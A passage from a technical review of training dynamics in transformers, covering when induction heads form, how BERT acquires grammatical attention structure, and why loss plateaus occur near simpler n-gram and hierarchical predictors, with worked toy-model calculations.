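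A real model has spare copies of each part. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. Accuracy was about 98% both with only the strongest head switched on and with only that head switched off. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so someone relying on removal experiments could easily overlook a working induction head. Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one second-layer head at a time. Every head learned the task alone, but later than the full set did.

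Two further results suggest that the circuit can explain the jump in the loss without a sudden change in the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small model's training to 19 numbers, three of which together form an induction head. Training only those three gave nearly the same curve, slightly sped up. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over the whole run rather than clustered at the jump. The circuit kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step window around the jump.

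### Predicting when induction heads form

In ordinary language-model training, two settings predict the timing well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (sequences per step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence), and recorded when the best prefix-matching score began to climb. The number of steps U until then followed

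U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With sequences of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16, induction heads would form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, they would form after about 780 steps, or 410 million tokens. Larger batches thus reduce the number of steps needed but increase the number of tokens, so the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported does not apply to all batch sizes. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

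The predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts are steps multiplied by B and C, which vary greatly between runs, so even a rule that predicted the same number of steps for every run would correlate well with the observed counts. It is more convincing that the pattern held across three seeds in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated.

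Repetition in the data affected whether induction heads formed and how strong they became, with no clear effect on when. Aoyama and colleagues distinguished two properties. Frequency is how often a token comes up again after an earlier appearance in the same sequence, and reliability is how often the same successor then follows. They trained 60 models on text generated with different values of the two and found a boundary at roughly

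reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of positions repeat an earlier token, the same successor has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% do, it has to follow about 89% of the time. Reliability mattered more than frequency, which makes sense because a head that copies unreliable successors will often raise the probability of the wrong token. Models trained on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, probably because few token pairs recur in so short a span.

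Models that formed induction heads earlier did not always reach a lower final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens and every run limited to a billion training tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Above 64, the final loss rose again, while the heads formed at the same time or slightly earlier. This is poor evidence that early induction heads do harm, because a larger batch also means fewer updates on a fixed number of tokens, which could raise the final loss by itself.

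### Grammar in BERT

BERT's drop is much larger than the induction bump, and it covers two events. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues separated them in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They tracked syntactic attention structure, the tendency of particular heads to attend to a word's grammatical partners. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend from "nests" to its adjective "ugly", and another from "nests" to its verb "builds". They measured this structure by inferring each word's grammatical partner from the attention weights and counting how often the inferred partner was correct. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score.

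The attention structure rose sharply at the start of the loss drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply during the later part of the drop. The same order appeared in all three seeds and in an independent set of BERT replications.

An order of events doesn't show that one caused the next, so Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. With the sign reversed, it rewarded such attention. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

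| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss (nats) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the models' grammatical ability never rose sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for that rise. But suppression makes it harder for the model to use a word's grammatical partners for any purpose, and those are often the most informative words in the sentence, so some of the damage might have nothing to do with grammar. The suppressed models also still scored 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so they handled many of the sentence pairs some other way.

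Promoting the structure sped up early learning but led to the worst final loss in the table and did not improve grammar. Among ordinary BERT runs with different seeds, those with more of the structure were not more capable.

Suppression also revealed a different, abrupt drop in the loss at around step 6,000, well before the attention structure normally forms. For a while, the suppressed models were ahead of ordinary BERT. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a competing strategy that uses the whole sequence with less regard to which words are nearby, though they identify this strategy less precisely than the grammatical one.

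This suggested that a short period of suppression might combine the benefits of both strategies. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, and the attention structure then formed sooner and more strongly. The advantage was small and no longer statistically significant in longer runs. When the penalty was lifted well after step 6,000, the structure did not make its usual sharp rise. Lifting it during the early drop left the models worse on every measure than lifting it before or after.

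## Do the plateaus match exact simpler predictors?

With natural text, researchers have to infer what a model has learned from attention weights, correlations or the losses on single words. Synthetic data allow a stricter test, because researchers who know the rules that generate the sequences can calculate the lowest loss each simpler predictor can achieve. If these predictors explain the plateaus, the training loss should flatten at those values.

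A loss that equals one of the calculated values at a single moment is weak evidence of a match, because a falling loss curve passes through every value between its start and its end. The loss has to stay near the calculated value for a while.

### Markov chains with a new table for each sequence

In the two-token language from the first section, the switching probabilities were the same in every sequence, so a model could store them in its weights. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, gave each training sequence its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Token frequencies average out to an even split over the whole training set, so they don't help the model predict the next token. The model has to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence, as in-context n-gram predictors do.

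Suppose the sequence so far is

A A A A B B B A A A B B

The in-context unigram predictor counts seven As and five Bs, so it gives B a probability of 5/12, or 0.42. The in-context bigram predictor looks only at what followed the earlier Bs. There are four of these, and B followed three times and A once. Edelman and colleagues' version of the predictor adds one to each count, which is correct when all transition tables are equally likely in advance:

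P(next is j, given current token i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here c_ij is how often j has followed i, N_i is how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. This gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the next token is B, the unigram predictor's loss is 0.88 nats and the bigram predictor's is 0.41. If it is A, the losses are 0.54 and 1.10. The bigram predictor is better on average but not on every token.

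A two-layer transformer can compute the bigram counts with the induction circuit from the previous section. The second head only has to spread its attention over every position that follows an earlier B and average the tokens there. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

The models were small two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks, trained on sequences of 100 tokens, usually with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. The error fell quickly to the in-context unigram level, improved only slightly for a long time, and then fell quickly again to near the best possible value. Ten runs with different seeds all followed this pattern, though the second drop came at different times. In one-layer models, the second drop never happened.

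During the plateau, the model's predictions were much closer in KL divergence to the unigram predictor's than to the bigram predictor's. When the loss dropped, they moved closer to the bigram predictor's and further from the unigram predictor's. The model was therefore unlike the "timid repeater", which had the unigram predictor's loss but made different predictions.

Longer dependencies added more phases. When the next token depended on the two before it, a model with three heads per layer passed through four phases: uniform guessing, then in-context unigrams, bigrams and trigrams. Models with one head per layer did no better than bigrams. Varre and colleagues studied 4-grams, and their plateaus also matched the losses of the shorter n-gram predictors. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data, so their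 result may not apply to a model that sees the same few sequences repeatedly.

### Does the unigram solution delay the bigram one?

Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram predictor delays learning of the full solution. They tested this by changing how they sampled the transition tables for two-token chains. At one extreme, the next token hardly depended on the current one, so the unigram predictor was nearly optimal. At the other, a switch from A to B was about as likely as a switch from B to A, so both tokens were about equally common in the long run and the unigram predictor did little better than guessing. Models trained on this second kind of table learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when the researchers evaluated them on the original kind.

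This fits the idea that the unigram solution is a distraction, but the change also made bigrams more useful for prediction. For a predictor given the table, the average gap between the unigram and bigram losses is about 0.08 nats when the two switching probabilities are random and independent, and 0.19 nats when they are random but always equal. A bigger gap gives gradient descent a stronger signal, which could speed up learning even if the unigram solution is not a distraction.

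Their calculations offer some separate support. They reduced the transformer to two sets of weights, one for how far back the first layer looks and one for which tokens the second layer matches. Starting from even weights, the first gradient step already moves the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but it moves the first layer towards the current token instead of the previous one, which the solution needs. While the second layer is still nearly untrained, looking at the current token amounts to counting tokens, which is the unigram solution. The previous token gets the most weight only after the second step. When the two switching probabilities are equal, this early preference for the current token disappears.

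However, when Edelman and colleagues trained this reduced model, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution. The calculation explains why training leans towards token counts at first, but it can't fully explain the transformer's long plateau.

Plateaus are also harder to match to predictors when the predictors' losses are close together. With a larger vocabulary, random transition tables produce more even long-run frequencies, so the unigram predictor gets closer to uniform guessing. In runs with more tokens, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen the sequences to 200 before they could see a unigram phase. The loss also plateaued with shorter sequences, but the unigram and bigram predictors were too similar there to tell which one the model was following.

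### Sentences that grow from a tree

In a Markov chain, each symbol depends directly on only the last few, but words far apart in a real sentence can depend on each other because they belong to the same phrase or clause. The random hierarchy model imitates this. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair, replaces each symbol in that pair with another pair, and so on. The last row of symbols is the sentence, and the transformer receives only that row. The researcher draws the replacement rules at random once and keeps them fixed. Each symbol has several equally likely rules, and no pair can come from two different symbols. Someone who knows the rules can therefore work back from the sentence to every hidden symbol above it.

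*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) used a grammar with 32 symbols at each level, eight rules per symbol and five levels of rules, so its sentences are 32 tokens long. Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are grammatical at each level, so knowing one token in a pair considerably narrows down the other.

Two tokens are related only through their lowest common ancestor, the lowest symbol above both of them. Tokens 31 and 32 come from the same pair, so they are fairly strongly related. Token 30, in the neighbouring pair, shares only a grandparent with token 32, and token 1 shares only the symbol at the top. Cagnetta and Acevedo estimate that the typical correlation between two tokens becomes about eight times weaker with each extra level between them and their common ancestor. This factor equals the number of rules per symbol, because each random choice of a rule loses some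 of the information passed down.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, use this weakening to explain why more data reveals longer-range structure. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, restates the argument. What the model can learn depends on how strongly the last token correlates with earlier segments of the sentence, because the model can use those correlations to build representations of the hidden symbols. Each level therefore requires a different amount of data.

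A rough calculation explains why the amounts differ so much. Sampling noise in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so a correlation eight times weaker takes about 64 times as many sentences to detect. A token's correlation with the hidden parent symbol of a distant pair is about 2.8 times stronger than its correlation with the individual tokens in that pair, so detecting it takes about an eighth of the data. A model that has learned the lowest rules can therefore learn the next ones much more easily.

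This account concerns how much data a model needs, whereas a training curve is plotted against training steps. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's run, the two were equivalent for the first 262,144 steps, which made up one pass through the 268 million training sentences. All but the last of the levels below appeared during that pass.

### Calculated and measured levels

If a model knows only the lowest d levels of rules, it can make use of relations within blocks of 2^d tokens but has to treat different blocks as independent. Its best possible loss follows from counting the random choices in a block. One choice is the symbol at the top of the block, from v possibilities. The other 2^d − 1 are choices among m rules. The average loss per token is

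L_d = [ln v + (2^d − 1) · ln m] / 2^d

With v = 32 and m = 8, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 32, or 3.466 nats per token. For a model that has learned the pairs, each block of two tokens involves one symbol choice (ln 32) and one rule choice (ln 8, or 2.079), so the loss is (3.466 + 2.079)/2 = 2.773. A block of four tokens involves one symbol choice and three rule choices, so the loss is (3.466 + 3 × 2.079)/4 = 2.426.

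Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer and compared its loss with these values. They did the same for the last token alone, which has the whole rest of the sentence as context and is therefore easier to predict:

| Levels of rules known | Average loss, calculated | Average loss, measured | Last token, calculated | Last token, measured | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.426 | 2.431 | 0.945 | 0.990 | 2,048 |
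| 3 | 2.253 | 2.256 | 0.387 | 0.392 | 23,552 |
| 4 | 2.166 | 2.166 | 0.201 | 0.202 | 93,184 |
| 5 (all) | 2.123 | 2.124 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 1,048,576 |

The flat stretches in the curve establish that the plateaus exist. The close agreement does not establish this by itself, because the researchers picked these checkpoints for lying on plateaus. It does show that the plateaus lie close to the calculated loss values, and the calculation has no adjustable numbers. The poorest match is on the last token at step 2,048, where the loss was still 0.045 nats above the calculated value.

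The table omits the level for a model that knows only the pairs because the loss passed it within the first few hundred steps without a visible plateau. This is surprising if one expects a plateau at every simpler predictor. Learning the pairs lowers the average loss by 0.693 nats, more than all the later levels combined, because each level lowers the loss half as much as the one before. All these results come from one grammar and one training run, so the exact step numbers mean little.

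Measurements inside the network fit the levels fairly well. Cagnetta and Acevedo compared the activations (the numbers a layer outputs at each position) at the second-to-last token with those at earlier tokens. If the model carries a hidden symbol forward, its activations should stay similar across the tokens below that symbol. In the fourth layer, only neighbouring positions were clearly similar at the checkpoint where the loss implied two known levels. The similarity reached back three tokens at the next checkpoint and seven at the one after.

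Each of these spans appeared one plateau after the model seemed, from its loss, to have learned the corresponding symbol. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that the model carries a symbol forward only once it is learning the symbol's parent, but say that testing this would require analyzing the intermediate checkpoints in more detail.

### When the shape of the tree varies

In the random hierarchy model, every sentence has the same tree, so a token's position determines which tokens it is grouped with. Natural sentences have varying trees. Parley studied a version in which each symbol expands into either two or three symbols, with equal probability. With eight symbols per level and three levels of rules, the sentences have 8 to 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley trained transformers to predict only the last token and tested them on sentences in which every symbol had expanded into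 three, a shape that only about one in 8,000 training sentences has.

In this grammar, a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. If the model knows that the last three tokens form a triple, about two of the eight tokens can complete it, and the loss is about ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But the last two tokens might instead form a pair that happens to follow some other token. About two tokens can complete that pair, and they need not be the same two. A model that can't distinguish the cases has to spread its probability over both sets. With f for the grammatical fraction, its loss is approximately

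ln(v · f) + (1 − f) · ln 2 = 0.693 + 0.75 × 0.693 = 1.213

The transformers' first plateau closely matched this value. The loss then fell to the 0.693 level, and later to two lower levels that require deeper rules.

For variable trees, Parley computed the deeper levels numerically, by running the optimal parsing algorithm with knowledge of only some of the rules. Its statement that all these levels can be computed analytically is therefore slightly too strong. The numerical results nearly match the levels for fixed trees, which do have a formula, as long as no more than about three-eighths of the possible pairs and triples are grammatical.

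To find out which hidden symbols the model represented at each level, Parley trained probes, simple classifiers for reading a symbol from the model's activations. The symbol above tokens 22–24 became readable first, when the loss reached 0.693. This makes sense because a grammatical triple just before the last three tokens is strong evidence that those three form a triple too. The symbol above tokens 19–21 became readable at the next level. Together, the two symbols limit what can stand above the final triple, but neither alone would improve the prediction. The symbol above the first nine tokens became readable only at the final level.

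A probe can partly recover a hidden symbol that the model hasn't computed, because the symbol correlates with the tokens below it. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that a probe recovers 11% to 23% of the variation in a parent symbol wherever the activations encode its children. Parley's comparison across checkpoints is less vulnerable to this problem, since a symbol that a probe could guess from the tokens alone should have been recoverable from the start of training. The comparison still doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

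A plateau at a calculated level is good evidence of which information a model uses, but not of how the model uses it. Training on fixed and on variable trees led to different computations at almost the same loss. With fixed trees, a three-layer transformer could make the best prediction for the first level of rules after its first layer, for the second level after its second layer, and so on. With variable trees, models with six or twelve layers encoded the most abstract symbol around the middle of the network and used the remaining layers to refine the prediction. Three-layer models never fully reached the final level on variable trees, even after about ten million steps.

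### Levels that the designers put there

Researchers built these datasets to have well-separated levels. All the rules for a symbol are equally likely, so none is so rare that the model would learn it long after the others at its level. Correlations weaken by a large factor from one level to the next, and Parley attributes the staged learning to this hierarchy of correlation strengths. The experiments show that a transformer's loss can fall in steps and that these steps can match simpler predictors very closely, but they don't show that natural text has the same kind of levels.

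The loss curves for single words pause at different times, so averaging the curves could hide the pauses. Grammatical relations vary in length and reliability from one sentence to the next, so any distinct loss levels they produce would probably blur too.

Cagnetta and Acevedo extended their measurements to natural text, using five pretrained language models. Activations in deeper layers stayed similar over longer stretches of text, as they did in the synthetic task. This suggests that finished language models also carry more abstract information over longer spans, but they measured no earlier checkpoints, so they could not tell whether the models had acquired this information in stages. Edelman and colleagues also left open how far their findings apply to language.

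Even in synthetic data, a well-separated level isn't enough to produce a plateau. In the random hierarchy model, the transformer's loss fell past the pair level without flattening, and in Edelman and colleagues' reduced model, the loss barely flattened at the unigram solution. A plateau also requires training to slow down near the simpler predictor. Varre and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer the gradient almost vanishes at the shorter n-gram solutions, so training should slow down there.

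## Why does training slow down near a simpler solution?

Training slows down near a simpler solution because further improvement depends on several parts whose effects multiply. The parts of an induction circuit delay one another for the same reason. A model with only four weights can plateau this way, and a short calculation gives the length of the plateau.

### A plateau from four weights

Suppose a model has to fit two target numbers, with strengths 3 and 1. It fits each with the product of two weights, s = u · v, and its loss is half the squared error, summed over both targets:

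L = ½(3 − s₁)² + ½(1 − s₂)²

The gradient on u has size (strength − s) · v, so it depends on both the error and the other weight, v. If all four weights start at 0.01, the error on the strong target is almost 3, but the gradient on each of its weights is only 0.03.

The path is easiest to calculate under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One unit of time corresponds to about 100 ordinary steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Two weights that start equal stay equal, and their product follows

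ds/dt = 2s · (strength − s)

While s is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of twice the strength, and it levels off as it nears the target. If s₀ is its starting value, it gets half-way at time

t = ln(strength/s₀ − 1) / (2 · strength)

With s₀ = 0.0001, the half-way times are 1.72 for the strong target and 4.61 for the weak one.

| Time | s₁ (target 3) | s₂ (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
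| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 2.97 | 0.015 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.039 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The loss falls from 5 to a plateau near 0.5, and then to 0. At the plateau, the model has fitted the strong target but almost none of the weak one. The plateau is short and slopes a little, but smaller initial weights make it longer and flatter. With s₀ = 0.00000001, the half-way times become 3.25 and 9.21, and the loss stays within 0.02 of 0.5 from time 4 to time 7.

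Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each drop in the loss, but not the drop itself. A product takes 4.39/(2 · strength) to grow from 10% to 90% of its target, wherever it started, which is 0.73 for the strong target and 2.20 for the weak one. The same drop therefore looks more abrupt on a plot of the whole run when the wait is longer. Larger initial weights remove the plateau. With s₀ = 0.1, the products reach half their targets at times 0.56 and 1.10, and the loss passes 0.5 without levelling off.

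The delay comes from multiplying the weights. If each target had a single weight, s would change at the rate (strength − s), which is fastest at the start. Both targets would reach the half-way point at time 0.69, with no plateau.

When u and v are both zero, both gradients are zero. Raising the two weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other makes their product negative and increases the loss, so this is a saddle point. The state with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 0 is also a saddle point, with a loss of exactly 0.5. Training starts near the saddle where the model has learned nothing, moves quickly towards the one where it has learned the strong target, slows down near it, and then moves on to the full solution. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Each saddle is a solution to part of the task, and the loss curve flattens as training passes close to it.

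### The gradient at a shorter n-gram rule

A transformer has far more weights and a different loss, so the toy model doesn't by itself explain the n-gram plateaus. Varre and colleagues start from an exact formula for the cross-entropy gradient. For any parameter θ,

∂L/∂θ = average over sequences of Σⱼ [p_model(j) − p_true(j)] · ∂ log p_model(j)/∂θ

where j runs over the possible next tokens. The bracket is the prediction error. The factor after it is the score, which measures how much a small change in θ would change the log-probability of token j. The gradient can be zero while the errors are large, provided that the products cancel on average.

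This happens in the two-token language, where B follows A with probability 0.1 and follows B with probability 0.7. The unigram predictor always gives B a probability of 0.25. Its error is +0.15 after an A and −0.45 after a B. Since A makes up 75% of the tokens, the average error is

0.75 × 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0

A parameter that favours B equally after every token therefore has a gradient of zero. A parameter that favours B only after another B would not. Only the −0.45 contributes to its gradient, which is 0.25 × (−0.45) ≈ −0.11, so training would start to raise it immediately. A model that can look up the current token directly so has no flat spot at the unigram rule. This agrees with the calculations of Im and colleagues, in which the output weights learn bigrams from the first step.

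The general argument concerns a model that predicts from a suffix, meaning the last few tokens of the sequence:

1. Suppose that at the current parameters, the score depends only on the suffix and on the transition table that generated the sequence.
2. Put all sequences with the same table and suffix into one group. The score is constant within a group, so it factors out of the group's average.
3. What remains is the model's prediction minus the group's average of the true probabilities. By definition, that average is the probability of the next token given the suffix alone.
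4. If the model already predicts this probability, the difference is zero in every group, and so the whole gradient is zero.

Training therefore slows near a solution that predicts correctly from the suffix only if no small change to a single weight would bring earlier tokens into the prediction. A table lookup fails this condition, but attention can satisfy it because it needs two parts to use another earlier token.

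Varre and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer. It works like the statistical induction head of Edelman and colleagues, except that additional first-layer heads copy the token two places back, three places back, and so on, which lets the second layer match longer histories. To turn a trigram predictor into a bigram predictor, they set to zero both the output of the head that copies the token two places back and the second-layer weights applied to that output. With both at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero, as in the toy model when u and v are both zero.

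The gradient vanishes completely only in a limit, which is why Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never gives a position exactly zero weight, so some attention leaks to positions that don't match. Up to a constant, their bound on the leak's contribution to the gradient is

T · √c · e^(−c)

where T is the length of the sequence and c is the scale of the attention parameters. For a sequence of 32 tokens, this is about 0.005 at c = 10 and 0.0000003 at c = 20, so sharp attention soon makes the leak negligible.

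The other contribution arises because token frequencies in a finite sequence differ from the true probabilities. It is proportional to √c times the expected squared error of those frequencies. Varre and colleagues state that this error shrinks exponentially with T, which looks too fast, because the expected squared error of a frequency estimate normally shrinks as 1/T. Their conclusion would still hold at the slower rate, since √c/T goes to zero when c grows in proportion to T. But the gradient would vanish much more slowly, and sequences of ordinary length would be further from the limit than the theorem implies.

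The paper's experiment was far from the limit. The sequences had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, so there were only about 30 occurrences spread across 25 possible two-token histories. The test loss still had clear plateaus. The two first-layer heads began with even attention, both attended to the previous token during the bigram plateau, and then one of them moved to the token before that. The proof's main construction switches off the spare head, whereas in the trained model it duplicated the other head. The result also covers this case, as long as no head supplies information from further back.

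### Flat spots that training never reaches

A near-zero gradient at a point means that training would slow down there, but doesn't show that training reaches it. The toy model has another saddle at s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, where the loss is 4.5. Training never comes near it from equal starting weights, because the strong product grows three times as fast as the weak one. For the weak target to be learned first, the strong product would have to start more than 30 million times smaller than the weak one.

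The same gap exists for n-grams. When the researchers draw the transition tables uniformly at random, the token before last is on average as informative as the last one. Varre and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, a rule that matches only the token before last is also near-stationary. The loss surface therefore has more flat spots than the trained model reached, and the theorem doesn't explain why both heads settled on the previous token. The theorem also doesn't cover curvature, so it can't be used to predict how long training would stay at a flat spot, or whether it would leave. The tied-weight models of Makkuva and colleagues, for example, never left the unigram rule.

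Predicting the order of the learning stages and the length of the plateau requires analyzing how the parameters change during training. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a two-layer transformer reduced to six trainable parameters. The input is a sequence of L random numbers, and the model has two outputs. One has to equal the third number from the end, which is about the easiest 4-gram rule. The other has to match the output of an induction head, which finds earlier numbers similar to the last one and averages the numbers that follow them.

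Wang and colleagues trained the first layer until it copied the previous number to each position, froze it, and then trained the second layer. The model soon removed 99% of the loss on the 4-gram output, when at least 99% of the loss on the induction output was still there. The induction head then took a time proportional to

(1 + α)² · L · ln(1/σ) / w²

Here σ is the starting value of every parameter, α is the weight of the 4-gram target relative to the induction target, and w sets how sharply the target induction head distinguishes similar numbers from dissimilar ones.

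The factor ln(1/σ) arises for the same reason as the delay in the toy model: the strength of the matching is the product of a query weight and a key weight, which both start small. The 4-gram head isn't delayed because it only has to find a fixed position, which a single parameter controls. The other factors measure how weak the signal is. A larger α or a longer sequence makes the induction output a smaller share of the total loss. Reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the wait, and raising α from 1 to 3 quadruples it.

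The dependence on length probably doesn't carry over to language models. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer steps when the context was longer. The difference may arise because the small model makes one prediction per sequence, whereas a language model predicts every token in its context, and longer contexts contain more repetitions to learn from.

### Heads that start out doing the same job

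In the trigram experiment, two heads attended to the same token before one switched to another token. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied this behaviour in a task that needs only one attention layer. The next token depends on the 12 tokens before it, which form three groups of four positions. Each group has a fixed matrix that turns its tokens into scores for the next token. The matrices differ in magnitude, so each group has a different amount of influence.

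Yüksel and colleagues trained single-layer transformers with three attention heads. Attention was even at the start. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one had moved to the middle group while the other two stayed, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. They call the period of overlap competitive and the later period, when the heads divide the groups among themselves, cooperative.

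Yüksel and colleagues also trained models that could see only the last 4 or the last 8 tokens. As the full model's attention changed, its predictions came close to those of the 4-token model, then shifted toward those of the 8-token model, and finally moved away from those too. In this default set-up, the strongest group is also the most recent, so either property could explain why the heads learn it first. But the same shift from competition to cooperation appeared when the researchers reversed the order of the groups, so recency is an unlikely explanation.

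A simplified version of the task, with squared loss and gradient flow, helps explain the sequence. Every head starts with nearly even attention, so the strongest group gives every head its largest gradient. If the heads start out identical and already lean towards the strongest group, they converge to a saddle point where each supplies an equal share of that group's contribution, such as a third each with three heads. A head needs both attention to the middle group's positions and a value matrix suited to them to be useful on that group, and each helps only to the extent that the other is present.

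When a head leaves, the others compensate. With three heads, the two that stay increase their shares from a third to a half each. The departing head begins to learn the matrix for the middle group while it still attends to the strongest group, which adds an error to the output. The remaining heads also cancel this error by learning its opposite, and the correction fades as the departing head's attention moves away. Yüksel and colleagues found the same cancelling pattern in a small transformer that they trained on the original task. This pattern supports the theory better than the existence of stages alone, which many mechanisms could produce.

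How long the heads stay together depends on how different they were at the start. If they begin within a small distance ε of each other, they provably stay close for at least a time proportional to ln(1/ε), so squaring a small difference doubles the guaranteed time. At ε = 0 they never separate. In the experiment with exactly identical heads, the model learned the strongest pattern and made no further progress. Noise from random batches can't separate identical heads, because they receive the same gradient from every batch.

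Clear stages also required the groups to differ in importance. When the matrices grew by a factor of 1.5 from one group to the next, the loss fell in three distinct stages, and at 1.3 the stages partly merged. When the groups were equally important, the loss fell in two stages, as the model learned one pattern and then the other two together. Chance differences between the heads determined which pattern came first. The toy model would have had a single drop here, since weights that start equal and have equal targets grow at the same rate. The transformer has an extra stage because its heads begin by learning the same pattern, even when that pattern is no more useful than the others.

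With less training data, the models went through fewer stages. A model trained on 600 sequences attended mostly to the two strongest groups and gave the weakest very little weight, even after it began to fit noise in its training data. The weakest group's signal is probably too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of that size. If training stops at the best validation loss, the resulting model therefore resembles a predictor that uses only the most important positions.

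The proof treats each phase separately and shows that the real heads stay near an idealised path for a limited time. For the departing head, it also replaces the exact equations with an approximation in which the other heads adjust much faster, and it assumes that the departing head doesn't return to the strongest group.

### Earlier theories of plateaus

The idea that identical units cause plateaus long predates transformers. In 1995, Saad and Solla studied small two-layer networks in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" of the same form. According to the summary in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), the error passes through a long plateau during which each of the student's hidden neurons resembles all of the teacher's neurons equally. Small initial differences between the student's neurons grow exponentially,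 and the plateau ends when they are large enough for each neuron to specialise.

Fukumizu and Amari gave a geometric account in 2000. If two hidden neurons compute the same function, a smaller network can replace them with one. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) describes how the gradient stays close to zero when the parameters approach a region where neurons are duplicated in this way. The best solution for the smaller network becomes a set of points with zero gradient in the larger one, because two identical neurons can divide the output between them in any proportion. As with the attention heads, neurons that are exactly identical never separate.

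The four-weight model belongs to a different line of work, on deep linear networks. These have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them, so the network is a product of matrices. In 2014, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found exact solutions for how these networks train. The singular values of the relation between inputs and targets, which measure how strongly the data vary along each independent direction, act like the strengths 3 and 1 in the four-weight model. The network learns the strongest direction first and each weaker one after a longer wait.

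Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to transformers in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. They proved that, in transformers with diagonal weight matrices and small initial weights, the difference between the current and initial weights increases in rank step by step. In the toy model, the matrix with s₁ and s₂ on its diagonal goes from nearly rank 0 to nearly rank 1 and then to rank 2. In their experiments with image models, rank also increased gradually, more clearly on ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. Rank can increase without a visible plateau in the loss, so these results support the mechanism more than they explain any particular loss curve.

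Also in 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz connected the delay to the structure of the task in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*. They defined a task's "leap" as, roughly, the largest number of new input variables that a network must discover at once. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1, because x₁ is useful alone and makes x₂ easier to find. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because none of its variables is useful without the other two. They conjectured that with d input variables, training time is about d to the power of the leap, or d² if the leap is smaller than 2. With 100 variables, training time would be about 10,000 for a leap of 2 and a million for a leap of 3. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks and a class of targets.

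### How long does it take to leave a saddle?

In the toy model, the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the initial weights, because each product has two factors. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate what happens with more. In the simplest case, r equal weights multiply one another and each starts at a small value ε. Each then grows at a rate proportional to w^(r−1), since its gradient contains the product of all the others. With the other constants set to 1, the times for the weights to reach 0.1 are:

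| Small weights in the product | Time from 0.01 | Time from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

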